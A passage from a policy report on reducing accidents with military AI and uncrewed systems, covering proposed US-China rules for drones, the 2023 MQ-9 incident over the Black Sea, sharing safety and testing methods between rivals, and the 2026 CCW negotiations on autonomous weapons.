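Shugart recommends that the United States and its partners first declare that they will apply the existing rules to their own uncrewed systems. The United States would then ask China for small amendments to the 2014 and 2015 texts, and only later for new commitments, such as a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms. Either side could suspend everything except the nuclear ban at any time. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also lets a government drop the rules during a crisis, when an accident would be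 most dangerous and the suspension itself could look like preparation for an attack.

### A rehearsal in the South China Sea

CNAS tested these ideas in 2023 at a workshop in Washington with Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution. A participant from Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for the project, describes the set-up in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. In the scenario, set in 2030, China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands. The United States sends ships and aircraft to support the Philippines, and both sides deploy large numbers of uncrewed systems. The organizers gave each group of participants a different history of confidence-building measures before the crisis.

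Shugart's main finding was that in a full crisis one or both sides might set the measures aside, because uncrewed systems are useful for putting pressure on an opponent without killing anyone. Shugart calls such pressure a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, between a protest and an attack on a crewed ship. The measures could still help in normal times by preventing an accident that would start such a crisis.

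A strict rule against damaging drones makes everyday encounters safer. But it could also lead governments to regard the destruction of a drone as seriously as an attack on a crewed ship, and they would then lose a less escalatory way to use force. A sensible agreement would protect drones from harassment in peacetime without promising retaliation for the loss of one.

According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants also concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refuses. Shugart argues that American drones would probably follow similar rules anyway, and that a careful driver has fewer accidents even among reckless ones. This comparison works for collisions but less well if Beijing suspects a trap, and Shugart concedes that an American initiative might increase Chinese suspicion.

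One exercise provides only limited evidence. The participants included American officials, military officers, AI company staff and scholars, but the subject was new. According to Founders Pledge, one participant remarked that people had spent more hours on such measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before. A commander could also ignore the agreement for more ordinary reasons than the ones participants gave, such as being tired or never having heard of it.

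### The MQ-9 over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023 Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it and flew in front of it, and one hit it. The drone crashed into the sea. Russia denied any contact, and the Pentagon then released video from the drone's camera. The harassment was deliberate, but the pilot who hit the drone may not have meant to, since a collision could have brought down the fighter too. If so, the collision was a military accident that resulted from intentional harassment.

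Very little law protected the drone. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, requires states to have "due regard" for civil aircraft when they regulate their military ones, as Maluf-Mas (2025) explains. Russia therefore had duties towards any airliner nearby, but not towards the Reaper, which was a military aircraft. A 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities covers hazardous lasers, interference with command networks, accidental entry into the other side's territory and conduct in jointly agreed caution areas. None of these categories includes a jet dumping fuel on a drone in international airspace.

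The 1972 agreement comes closest. It applies to the US Air Force as well as the Navy and governs how pilots approach the other side's aircraft, but its definition of aircraft covers only "manned" ones. Shugart writes that the Russian pilots' actions would have violated the agreement if the Reaper had had a crew.

A new text could close that gap by adding the words "or uncrewed" to the definition. It could also ban interference with a drone's sensors and propeller, and let the US Navy raise the case with the Russian attaché as a safety complaint. The drone's video would have been excellent evidence, since the Navy's instructions describe video as by far the most convincing kind. A rule against salvaging the other side's aircraft without consent, like the one in the 2014 US-China rules, would also help, since Russian officials said they would try to recover the drone.

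CNAS doubts that such rules would have prevented the collision, because a state that wants to break them can. It is probably right that they would not have stopped the harassment, though a minimum distance might have led Russian commanders to order their pilots to harass the drone from farther away. The two governments also did not need a new agreement to keep the incident from escalating, since nobody had died and their defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

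The incident would have been harder to contain if the drone had done the damage. Suppose the drone had been flying itself, swerved to avoid the fuel and killed a Russian pilot. Russia could have called this an attack, and the United States might not have known for days why the software made the drone swerve. Kahn's rules on responsibility are meant for such a case. Under them, the United States could accept responsibility for the death at once, without first proving what the software did, and both sides could leave the technical argument to a later meeting.

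### Emboldened crews and convenient malfunctions

Rules can encourage people to take risks. A captain who knows that the other side's boats will never fire first may sail closer to them. CNAS also warns that a rival might test how an uncrewed system's software reacts by provoking it. Crews might seek out more encounters once each one is safer, much as Lin-Greenberg expects states to have more confrontations over drones. The Cold War experience is mildly reassuring, since Lehman saw fewer incidents even though the two navies went on following each other for decades. But drone operators, unlike those navies' captains, are not risking their own lives, so the danger of overconfidence is greater now.

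A government might also order an attack and then blame the software. This excuse is tempting because outsiders cannot disprove it, and a rival that has heard it once may not believe a government whose software later does fail. A rule that holds the system's owner responsible whatever the cause would remove much of the benefit of lying. The owner would have to pay for the damage and keep similar systems out of the area until it had explained the failure. A state that badly wanted to sink a particular ship might still accept these consequences.

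Sending a notice of malfunction should carry a similar penalty. The agreement could say that when an owner declares a boat out of control, the other side may disable or sink it. A navy that lied would then usually lose the boat, and a warning sent before any damage would be much more believable than an excuse sent afterwards. However, an honest navy might delay its warning in the hope of regaining control, particularly if the boat carried secret equipment. Negotiators could reduce that temptation by requiring the other side to return the wreckage unopened, though few navies would trust a rival to do so.

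The yearly review would help expose false excuses. One unexplained failure proves little, but if a type of boat works perfectly everywhere else and repeatedly "malfunctions" beside the same disputed reef, the other side's officers will notice the pattern.

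## Sharing safety methods between rivals: nuclear locks and AI testing

A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon. It keeps anyone without the code from using the weapon, including the soldiers who guard it. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s. Its officials wanted the Soviet Union to know about them because an unauthorized Soviet launch would kill as many Americans as an authorized one. Rivals have a similar reason to help each other avoid accidents with military AI, as long as the help does not make the other side's weapons more effective.

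### What the locks do

The lock blocks a step that the weapon must complete before it can explode. Headquarters keeps the code and sends it only with an order to use the weapon. Later versions disable the weapon if someone enters too many wrong codes.

The locks grew partly out of worry about American bombs in Europe. Around 1960, a congressional group touring NATO bases found allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs, and a lone American soldier with a rifle guarding them. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

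These locks protect against theft and disobedience, but not against every accident. Other devices keep a bomb from exploding in a fire or a crash. No lock helps if a president sends the code because of a false alarm like those of 1979 and 1980. A code also gives no protection if people handle it carelessly. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the Air Force kept a similar code on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years, but the Air Force denies this.

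### What Washington shared and what it withheld

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American precautions against accidental war in a public speech in Michigan. Officials hoped that Moscow would copy the locks on American nuclear weapons and worry less about a rogue American officer. Telling Moscow about the locks carried little risk, since knowing that a lock exists does not help anyone break it or build a better missile. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but its leaders already had strong reasons to keep control of their weapons, so it is hard to say how much the American example influenced them.

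The United States was much less willing to share the technology itself. The Clinton administration refused to give it to China in the 1990s because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered giving Pakistan the locks but withheld them, and spent almost $100 million on other ways to secure Pakistan's arsenal, including helicopters and night-vision goggles.

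Secrecy was again one reason, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was another. The treaty forbids its five recognized nuclear powers to help any other state acquire nuclear weapons. China is one of the five and Pakistan is not, so the treaty was less of an obstacle to sharing with China. Pakistani officials also worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. Khalid Kidwai, who then oversaw Pakistan's nuclear forces, said that the country had developed its own codes.

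The political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the different outcomes partly to the complexity of the technology. In the 1960s, a general description of a lock was useful by itself. Later locks were so closely tied to a warhead's design that useful help would have required engineers from both countries to work together, which takes far more trust. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the secrecy was misguided and that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with locks.

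### What rivals could exchange about AI

States will probably accept ideas from a rival more readily than software. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered national security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable the AI systems they depend on. The order reflects the same fear that Pakistani officials had about American locks, and it rules out installing a Chinese safety module in an American drone. A Chinese description of how to test the drone would not give China a way to disable it.

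| Exchange | What a state could share | What it would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Test standards | The conditions to test in, such as snow, smoke and jamming | How its own weapons scored |
| Failure categories | Names and definitions | How often each failure happens |
| Accident reports | What kind of failure it was and how engineers fixed it | Details that would let an enemy cause it again |
| Safety research | Ways to detect that a model is facing unfamiliar conditions | Its training data |
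| Joint trials | How its testers look for faults in a public model | Anything about weapons in service |

Categories of failure are the easiest thing for rivals to share first. Puscas, in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, gives a precedent from cyber security, where members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed in 2013 to exchange lists of their national terms and later work towards a common glossary. For AI, Trump's memorandum already defines two useful terms. A system is reliable if it performs as required under given conditions, and robust if it keeps performing in varied conditions, including ones outside its intended use. A drone that recognizes tanks in every summer trial is reliable in summer, but it is robust only if it also recognizes them in other conditions, such as snow. If two governments use these words differently, they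 will misread each other's test results.

Even a category that seems technical can involve a legal judgement. The American definition of an "unintended engagement" that FAS quotes includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. Two armies could therefore agree on every fact of a strike and still disagree about whether it was an unintended engagement.

Better test methods would also make armies less tempted to skip tests. Suppose an army would accept a delay of up to four months to prevent the accidents that proper testing of a weapon would avoid. If the tests take six months, its commanders will want to skip them. But if a method learned from a rival cuts this to two months, the tests are worth doing even if the rival doesn't do them.

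Joint trials could help both sides even if they never discussed a real weapon. Suppose American and Chinese engineers separately search the same public image-recognition model for faults. The Americans find 20 and the Chinese find 15, with 10 on both lists. The Chinese team found half of the American team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which makes the total about 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. Neither team could make this estimate from its own list alone. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, but this is less likely if the engineers have different training.

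A 1999 US law restricts military exchanges with China that could expose advanced American capabilities, but makes an exception for search-and-rescue and humanitarian exercises. That exception might cover joint work on software that finds shipwreck survivors from the air. American and Chinese teams should exchange lists of faults and test procedures rather than an improved model, because a model that gets better at finding survivors may also get better at finding soldiers. Such work could begin unofficially. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), cited a dialogue between Tsinghua University and Brookings as an example of good practice.

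### Accident reports in civil aviation

Airlines and governments already exchange accident reports across hostile borders. Iran investigated the loss of Flight 752 under an annex to the Chicago Convention. The annex lets other countries take part if the aircraft was registered, designed or built there, or if its operator is based there. Investigators try to prevent the next accident rather than assign blame. They should send the other countries a preliminary report within 30 days and finish within a year if possible.

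Reports of near misses can be just as valuable. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew. Similarly, in 2003, a Patriot unit in Jordan saw false missile tracks, and nobody told the units in Kuwait.

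In 1976 the United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation near misses and had NASA run it, because NASA does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally does not penalize people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

Airlines in rival countries benefit from each other's reports because they fly the same aircraft. Rival armies mostly have different weapons, but some use the same commercial parts, such as the Nvidia computers that investigators found in Russian drones. If a flaw in one of these parts causes a failure once in 1,000 flights, an army that makes 300 test flights has a 26% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.999^300). If ten armies make 300 flights each and share what they find, the chance rises to 95%. These parts would be a good first subject for shared reports, although armies fighting each other would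 still have reason to hide flaws that the enemy had not found.

Governments have been much less open about military accidents. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Soviet divers recovered its flight recorders, and the Soviet government kept the recovery secret. Russia didn't give the tapes to the UN's aviation agency until 1993.

A neutral body could collect militaries' reports of failures, as NASA does with pilots' reports, but removing names would often not hide which military sent them. A report that an uncrewed vessel had capsized the boat towing it, for example, would be easy to trace to the US Navy. The body could also wait a year and publish only totals for each type of failure. Militaries would then learn which failures to test for, but sometimes too late to prevent another accident.

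Armed forces also have to collect reports of their own failures before they can share any. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would create an American repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic they use to choose targets.

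### What states have promised

European states built up their military confidence-building measures over fifteen years. Puscas recounts that 35 states agreed in 1975 to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities. They added verification in 1986, and by 1990 they were accepting inspections on their own territory and exchanging military data every year. When Puscas wrote, states had often called for such measures for AI but had not discussed their content in detail. Several states also insisted that the measures must not replace a binding treaty, the subject of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

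The most specific text on safety is the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they should define what each system is for and test it rigorously for those uses throughout its life. If a system keeps learning after it enters service, they should check that its safety features still work. Operators should learn the system's limits to reduce the risk of automation bias, and they should be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The rules are sensible, but the declaration is not binding, and each government decides for itself how much testing is enough.

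The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summits' closing texts has fallen:

| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 states | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | More than 50 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
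| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

Russia has endorsed none of the summit texts. The counts for the first two summits come from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, which doubts there will be a fourth. The 2026 figure comes from the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only Britain, France and Pakistan are on that list. Without India, the declaration gives India and Pakistan no common commitment on military AI, although an accident between them would be especially dangerous.

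The 2026 text is the most relevant to sharing. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, it calls for robust testing, risk assessments and training, and for states to share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security". A government can comply with that last clause without sharing anything. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed at first. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their adversaries.

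The comparison to a prisoner's dilemma is only partly right. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by ignoring the limits, whatever the other does. That may be true of limits on how a weapon can be used, but an army has reason to test its weapons even if its rival doesn't, because untested weapons may kill its own soldiers.

### The American testing rules in 2026

Directive 3000.09 sets the US rules for autonomous weapons. The 2023 version, still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), requires realistic tests, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new types of autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. Some weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt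 from the review. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption, even though Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. In 2023 Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A rival that reads the directive therefore cannot tell whether the United States does what it says it intends to do.

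Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum could strengthen or weaken testing. Its main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it criticizes earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy". But it also requires rigorous testing, calls for an AI test range, and gave agencies 120 days to write standard test methods, which the government may publish in part. Chinese engineers could read any method the government publishes without a treaty or a meeting. Congress's defence act for 2026 had already required a standard way to assess the Pentagon's AI models, according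 to the Institute for Law & AI.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). The Senate draft would write the existing review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it alone. It would also give more work to the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which checks whether weapons function in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

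The Pentagon is also in a hurry to field autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planned command should start operating by 1 October 2027, a year after Hegseth announced it. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. A short mission statement need not mention testing, and a single command could make tests more consistent across the armed services. But if its leaders have to choose between meeting a deadline and running another month of trials, a missed deadline would be more visible to their superiors than a shortened trial. Pressure to shorten tests can therefore come from within a country as well as from foreign rivals, as the V-22's funding deadline also showed.

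### Could a rival exploit what it learns?

An army that publishes its test results reveals its weapons' weaknesses to its enemies. If the results show that a drone's software often mistakes painted plywood for a tank, opponents can use plywood decoys. Sharing only the test methods is much safer but still carries some risk. A list of required tests shows what engineers worry about, and a missing test may show what they have overlooked. Tricks that fool one image-recognition model also often fool others, so both sides could learn how to fool real weapons during a joint trial on a public model.

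Researchers who find a security flaw in software usually give the company time to fix it before they publish it. Armies could likewise wait to share a flaw until they have fixed it, though they may need years to update every weapon. If they cannot fix a flaw, it may be sensible to share nothing about it.

Safer weapons may also be easier to deploy. Nuclear locks, for example, made it more acceptable to keep American bombs on allied bases. If a shared method prevents 80% of a drone's accidents, the total number will still rise once the army uses the drone more than five times as often. Rivals should therefore begin by sharing features that restrain a weapon without making it more effective, such as a timer that disarms a lost drone, or a nuclear lock, which makes a bomb slightly slower to use and no more powerful.

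### Promises that nobody can check

Nuclear inspectors can often learn what they need to know by taking measurements. Fujimoto and Benz cite two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system is safe. Researchers are developing methods to work out what happens inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. The system's owner could also install different software as soon as the inspectors left.

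This is a serious objection to relying on a rival's promise to test its weapons, but a weaker one to telling the rival how to test them. American officials could not inspect Soviet locks in the 1960s. If the Soviets had ignored the idea, the United States would have been no worse off, unless it had assumed they had adopted it and relaxed its own precautions. Similarly, a government can publish a good test for how AI weapons might misread warning shots and hope that its rival uses it, while still ordering its own ships to keep their distance from the rival's drones.

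## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

On 21 November 2026, states at a Geneva conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They gave a group of government experts two more years to write a text and left open whether it would be legally binding. The CCW has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and Ukraine.

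### A treaty in which everyone has a veto

The CCW dates from 1980. It is a short general treaty with five protocols attached, each about one kind of weapon, such as landmines or lasers meant to blind people. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol.

The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, even on procedure. The annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, because the parties had agreed only to a shortened format without a general debate. They last banned a weapon in 1995, when they adopted the protocol on blinding lasers. The veto does have a purpose, because rules on weapons help most when the states that have the weapons accept them, and those states would probably avoid a forum where they could be outvoted.

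Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so it could draft parts of an agreement without settling whether the result would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text (Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025)).

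### What the drafts say about accidents

Much of the text concerns accidents, although the experts wrote it mainly to protect civilians in war. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has these provisions:

| Provision | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| No use if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law of war requires | Unpredictable behaviour in unfamiliar conditions |
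| Limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | A lost drone that keeps searching |
| A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism that disables or destroys it | A weapon that nobody can recall |
| No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself, including through learning | Behaviour that nobody tested |
| Testing, including realistic simulations | Distribution shift |
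| Training, understandable displays and steps against automation bias | Crews that trust a wrong classification |
| Legal review before use and after important changes | An update that alters how the weapon picks targets |
| Investigation of incidents that may have broken the law of war | The same mistake happening again |

Most of these say what states "should" do, which is weaker than "shall" or "must".

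The limits on time and area may be the most useful, because they reduce accidents even if the software doesn't improve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone comes across something it would wrongly attack once in every ten hours of searching, on average. If it searches for five hours, the chance of at least one such encounter is about 39% (1 − e^(−0.5)). A limit of half an hour cuts that to about 5% (1 − e^(−0.05)). The limit on the number of attacks doesn't change the chance of a first mistake, but it restricts how many times a weapon with a bad model can repeat it.

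The provision on deactivation doesn't ensure that operators can recall a weapon after launch. A drone with no radio receiver, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, would comply if it had a timer that disabled it. The timer would stop it from searching all night, but nobody could call it back during the first half hour.

A draft from July 2026 improved on the December version in two ways, judging by the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", while the earlier version had mentioned only simulations. It also required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. "Traceable" presumably means that investigators can reconstruct what a weapon did, and "explainable" means that they can find out why.

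The ICRC also wanted to restore an older restriction, under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be civilian again by the time the weapon arrives. The school in Minab had also changed from military to civilian, though much more slowly. The restriction would also have ruled out an autonomous attack on a petrol station.

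### The last night in September

On 3 September the chair circulated another draft. In the automatic transcript, the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says he removed a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for going further and warned against diluting it.

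Delegations weakened the text the next day. According to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary of a Washington Post report, the United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and the changes came too fast for small delegations to follow. One deleted provision called for people to review targets identified by AI before a strike. The experts adopted the report in the early hours of 5 September, after stopping the clock so that it was officially still the 4th.

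According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or the design and development of weapons. It still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. The limits on time and area probably survived in some form, since Human Rights Watch does not list them as removed.

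Of these losses, traceability matters most for accidents, because a government without records would struggle to show that its drone had malfunctioned. The American position is also somewhat odd, because the Pentagon's 2023 directive contains rules similar to some that American lawyers helped delete. The United States may object only to having such rules in an international text. But the Pentagon was revising its directive at the time, so it may also have wanted to be free to loosen its own rules.

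The experts settled on a broad definition of an autonomous weapon. It depends on what a system "is capable of", and the chair put on record that the designers' purpose and the system's main function do not matter (UN). A Patriot battery would therefore seem to qualify even while its crew keeps it in manual mode. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning an attack have chosen the specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation, but within it if they name only a class of objects and let the software select the targets.

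### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia promptly blocked the agenda. Once it was under way, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed:

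| Time | Task under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, at first "with the presumption of a protocol" |
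| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Jurist, a legal news site, reports that under the final mandate, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

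Thöni has a point, though a small one. In 2021 the parties asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022)), so the verb is five years old, but the group's task is now to elaborate an instrument. Keeping "negotiate" would not have removed anyone's veto, since Russia could still have refused the finished treaty. The majority's main loss was the presumption that the result would bind states and contain prohibitions.

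It also lost time. A CCW protocol takes effect six months after twenty states accept it, and the protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years to take effect after it was adopted. Even if the experts recommend a protocol in late 2028 and all the states agree to it, it may not be in force before 2031.

### What the governments want

Russia gave its reasons at a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing argument for new preemptive restrictions. It expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians and wants each state to decide how people control them. In November, its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

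China was more accommodating, or at least vaguer. It told the same September meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but this did not commit it to supporting a treaty.

Russia and the United States are not the only states that object to a binding treaty. In September, Türkiye insisted that the experts' work should not become the basis of one. It did not want "control" to mean that a person must direct a weapon constantly, and it did not want to share source code or training data. A government with such views can stay quiet while others use their veto.

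The majority argue that the laws of war were written for human decision-makers. Austria added that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. The size of the majority depends on which positions are counted. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. In November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

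Ukraine has the most at stake on both sides of the argument over a treaty. Russian drones that choose their own targets have killed Ukrainian civilians, but Ukraine's army needs drones that keep working when Russia jams their radio links. If Ukraine joined a treaty that Russia ignored, more Ukrainian soldiers could die within weeks.

### What a treaty would add

The existing measures are voluntary, national or limited to particular pairs of rivals. A protocol would be harder to drop, because a state that leaves the CCW remains bound for a year, or until the war is over if it is at war when the year ends. This is an advantage over the proposed US-Chinese rules for uncrewed systems, most of which either side could suspend during a crisis.

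A protocol would also help armies that have no review process. According to Articles of War, a law blog at the US military academy at West Point, the experts' final report does little more than repeat the existing law of war. That may be true for the Pentagon, but an army that has just bought its first autonomous drones from abroad might have nobody who has thought about how to test them. A short list of duties would give it somewhere to start.

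The drafts would have a weaker effect on competition because they contain no inspections. In principle, a shared minimum of testing stops rivals from cutting corners to keep up with each other, but without inspections, a government that suspects its rival of skipping tests would remain suspicious.

### What it would miss

A treaty that used the experts' definition would not cover decision-support software. It would not have covered the attack on the school in Minab, because people decided to strike. The deleted provision on human review came closest to addressing this gap. Without a similar provision, a treaty could make things worse, because an army could avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by having a tired officer approve each target in a few seconds and claiming that a human was in control.

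Drafters could extend the duties on testing, training and automation bias to any software that recommends targets. They would struggle to define which software this covers, since an officer may also use a map or a search engine to pick a target. A narrower rule that might be workable would require anyone who approves a target suggested by software to check it against a source the software did not use.

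The text also deals poorly with peacetime accidents, including some of those most likely to start a war. Human Rights Watch says the final report covers only the law of war, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. The law of war mostly applies once an armed conflict exists. If an uncrewed boat rammed a rival's patrol ship in peacetime, the testing rules might have made the accident less likely, but the text would give the two governments very little help afterwards.

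The duty to investigate in the December draft is also narrow. It covers only incidents that may have violated the law of war, so it would not normally apply to friendly fire like the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The investigation would be internal, and the draft does not oblige a state to notify the country it has hit.

### Going around the veto

Løvold thinks states serious about the subject will now have to look elsewhere. The UN General Assembly is the obvious place, because it can decide by vote rather than consensus. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the Assembly adopted the treaty by a vote a few days later. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, and the chair of the Geneva experts briefed those consultations (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).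 Russia calls discussion in other forums counterproductive.

Willing states could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as others did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Their treaty could include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants and the July draft left out.

The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban. Supporters of the mine treaty reply that it still made mines disreputable and reduced the trade in them. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, decided to leave the treaty because they felt threatened. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure sooner, because armies already see these weapons as a way to overcome jamming.

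A treaty without the leading powers would do little to prevent the most dangerous accidents. The encounters that could lead to a major war involve American, Russian and Chinese forces, and the treaty would not change how any of them behave. It might also give Russia an excuse to abandon the talks in Geneva, where it at least has to explain its positions.

The case in favour is stronger for safety rules than for bans. A state that gives up a weapon its enemy keeps may lose battles, whereas timers and tests protect its own troops whether or not Russia adopts them too. Safety rules do reduce military effectiveness somewhat, since a drone that switches itself off after half an hour finds fewer targets, but giving up the drone would reduce it much more.

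By the same reasoning, governments need not wait for a treaty. They could put the December draft's provisions into national rules next year and require time limits and data recorders in their contracts with manufacturers. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a briefing on military purchasing at the March session, and describes purchasing as the stage at which armies specify how people and machines will work together. Governments can make such rules quickly but can also repeal them quickly, so the rules work best in countries whose parliaments or courts can notice when they change.

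The Geneva group could still fill the largest gap in its text by 2028. It could add a duty to warn another state promptly when an autonomous weapon is out of control, in peace as well as in war. This duty would not prohibit any weapon, and Moscow and Washington have had a similar one for nuclear accidents since 1971. Russia might still object, but its current reason for objecting would not apply.
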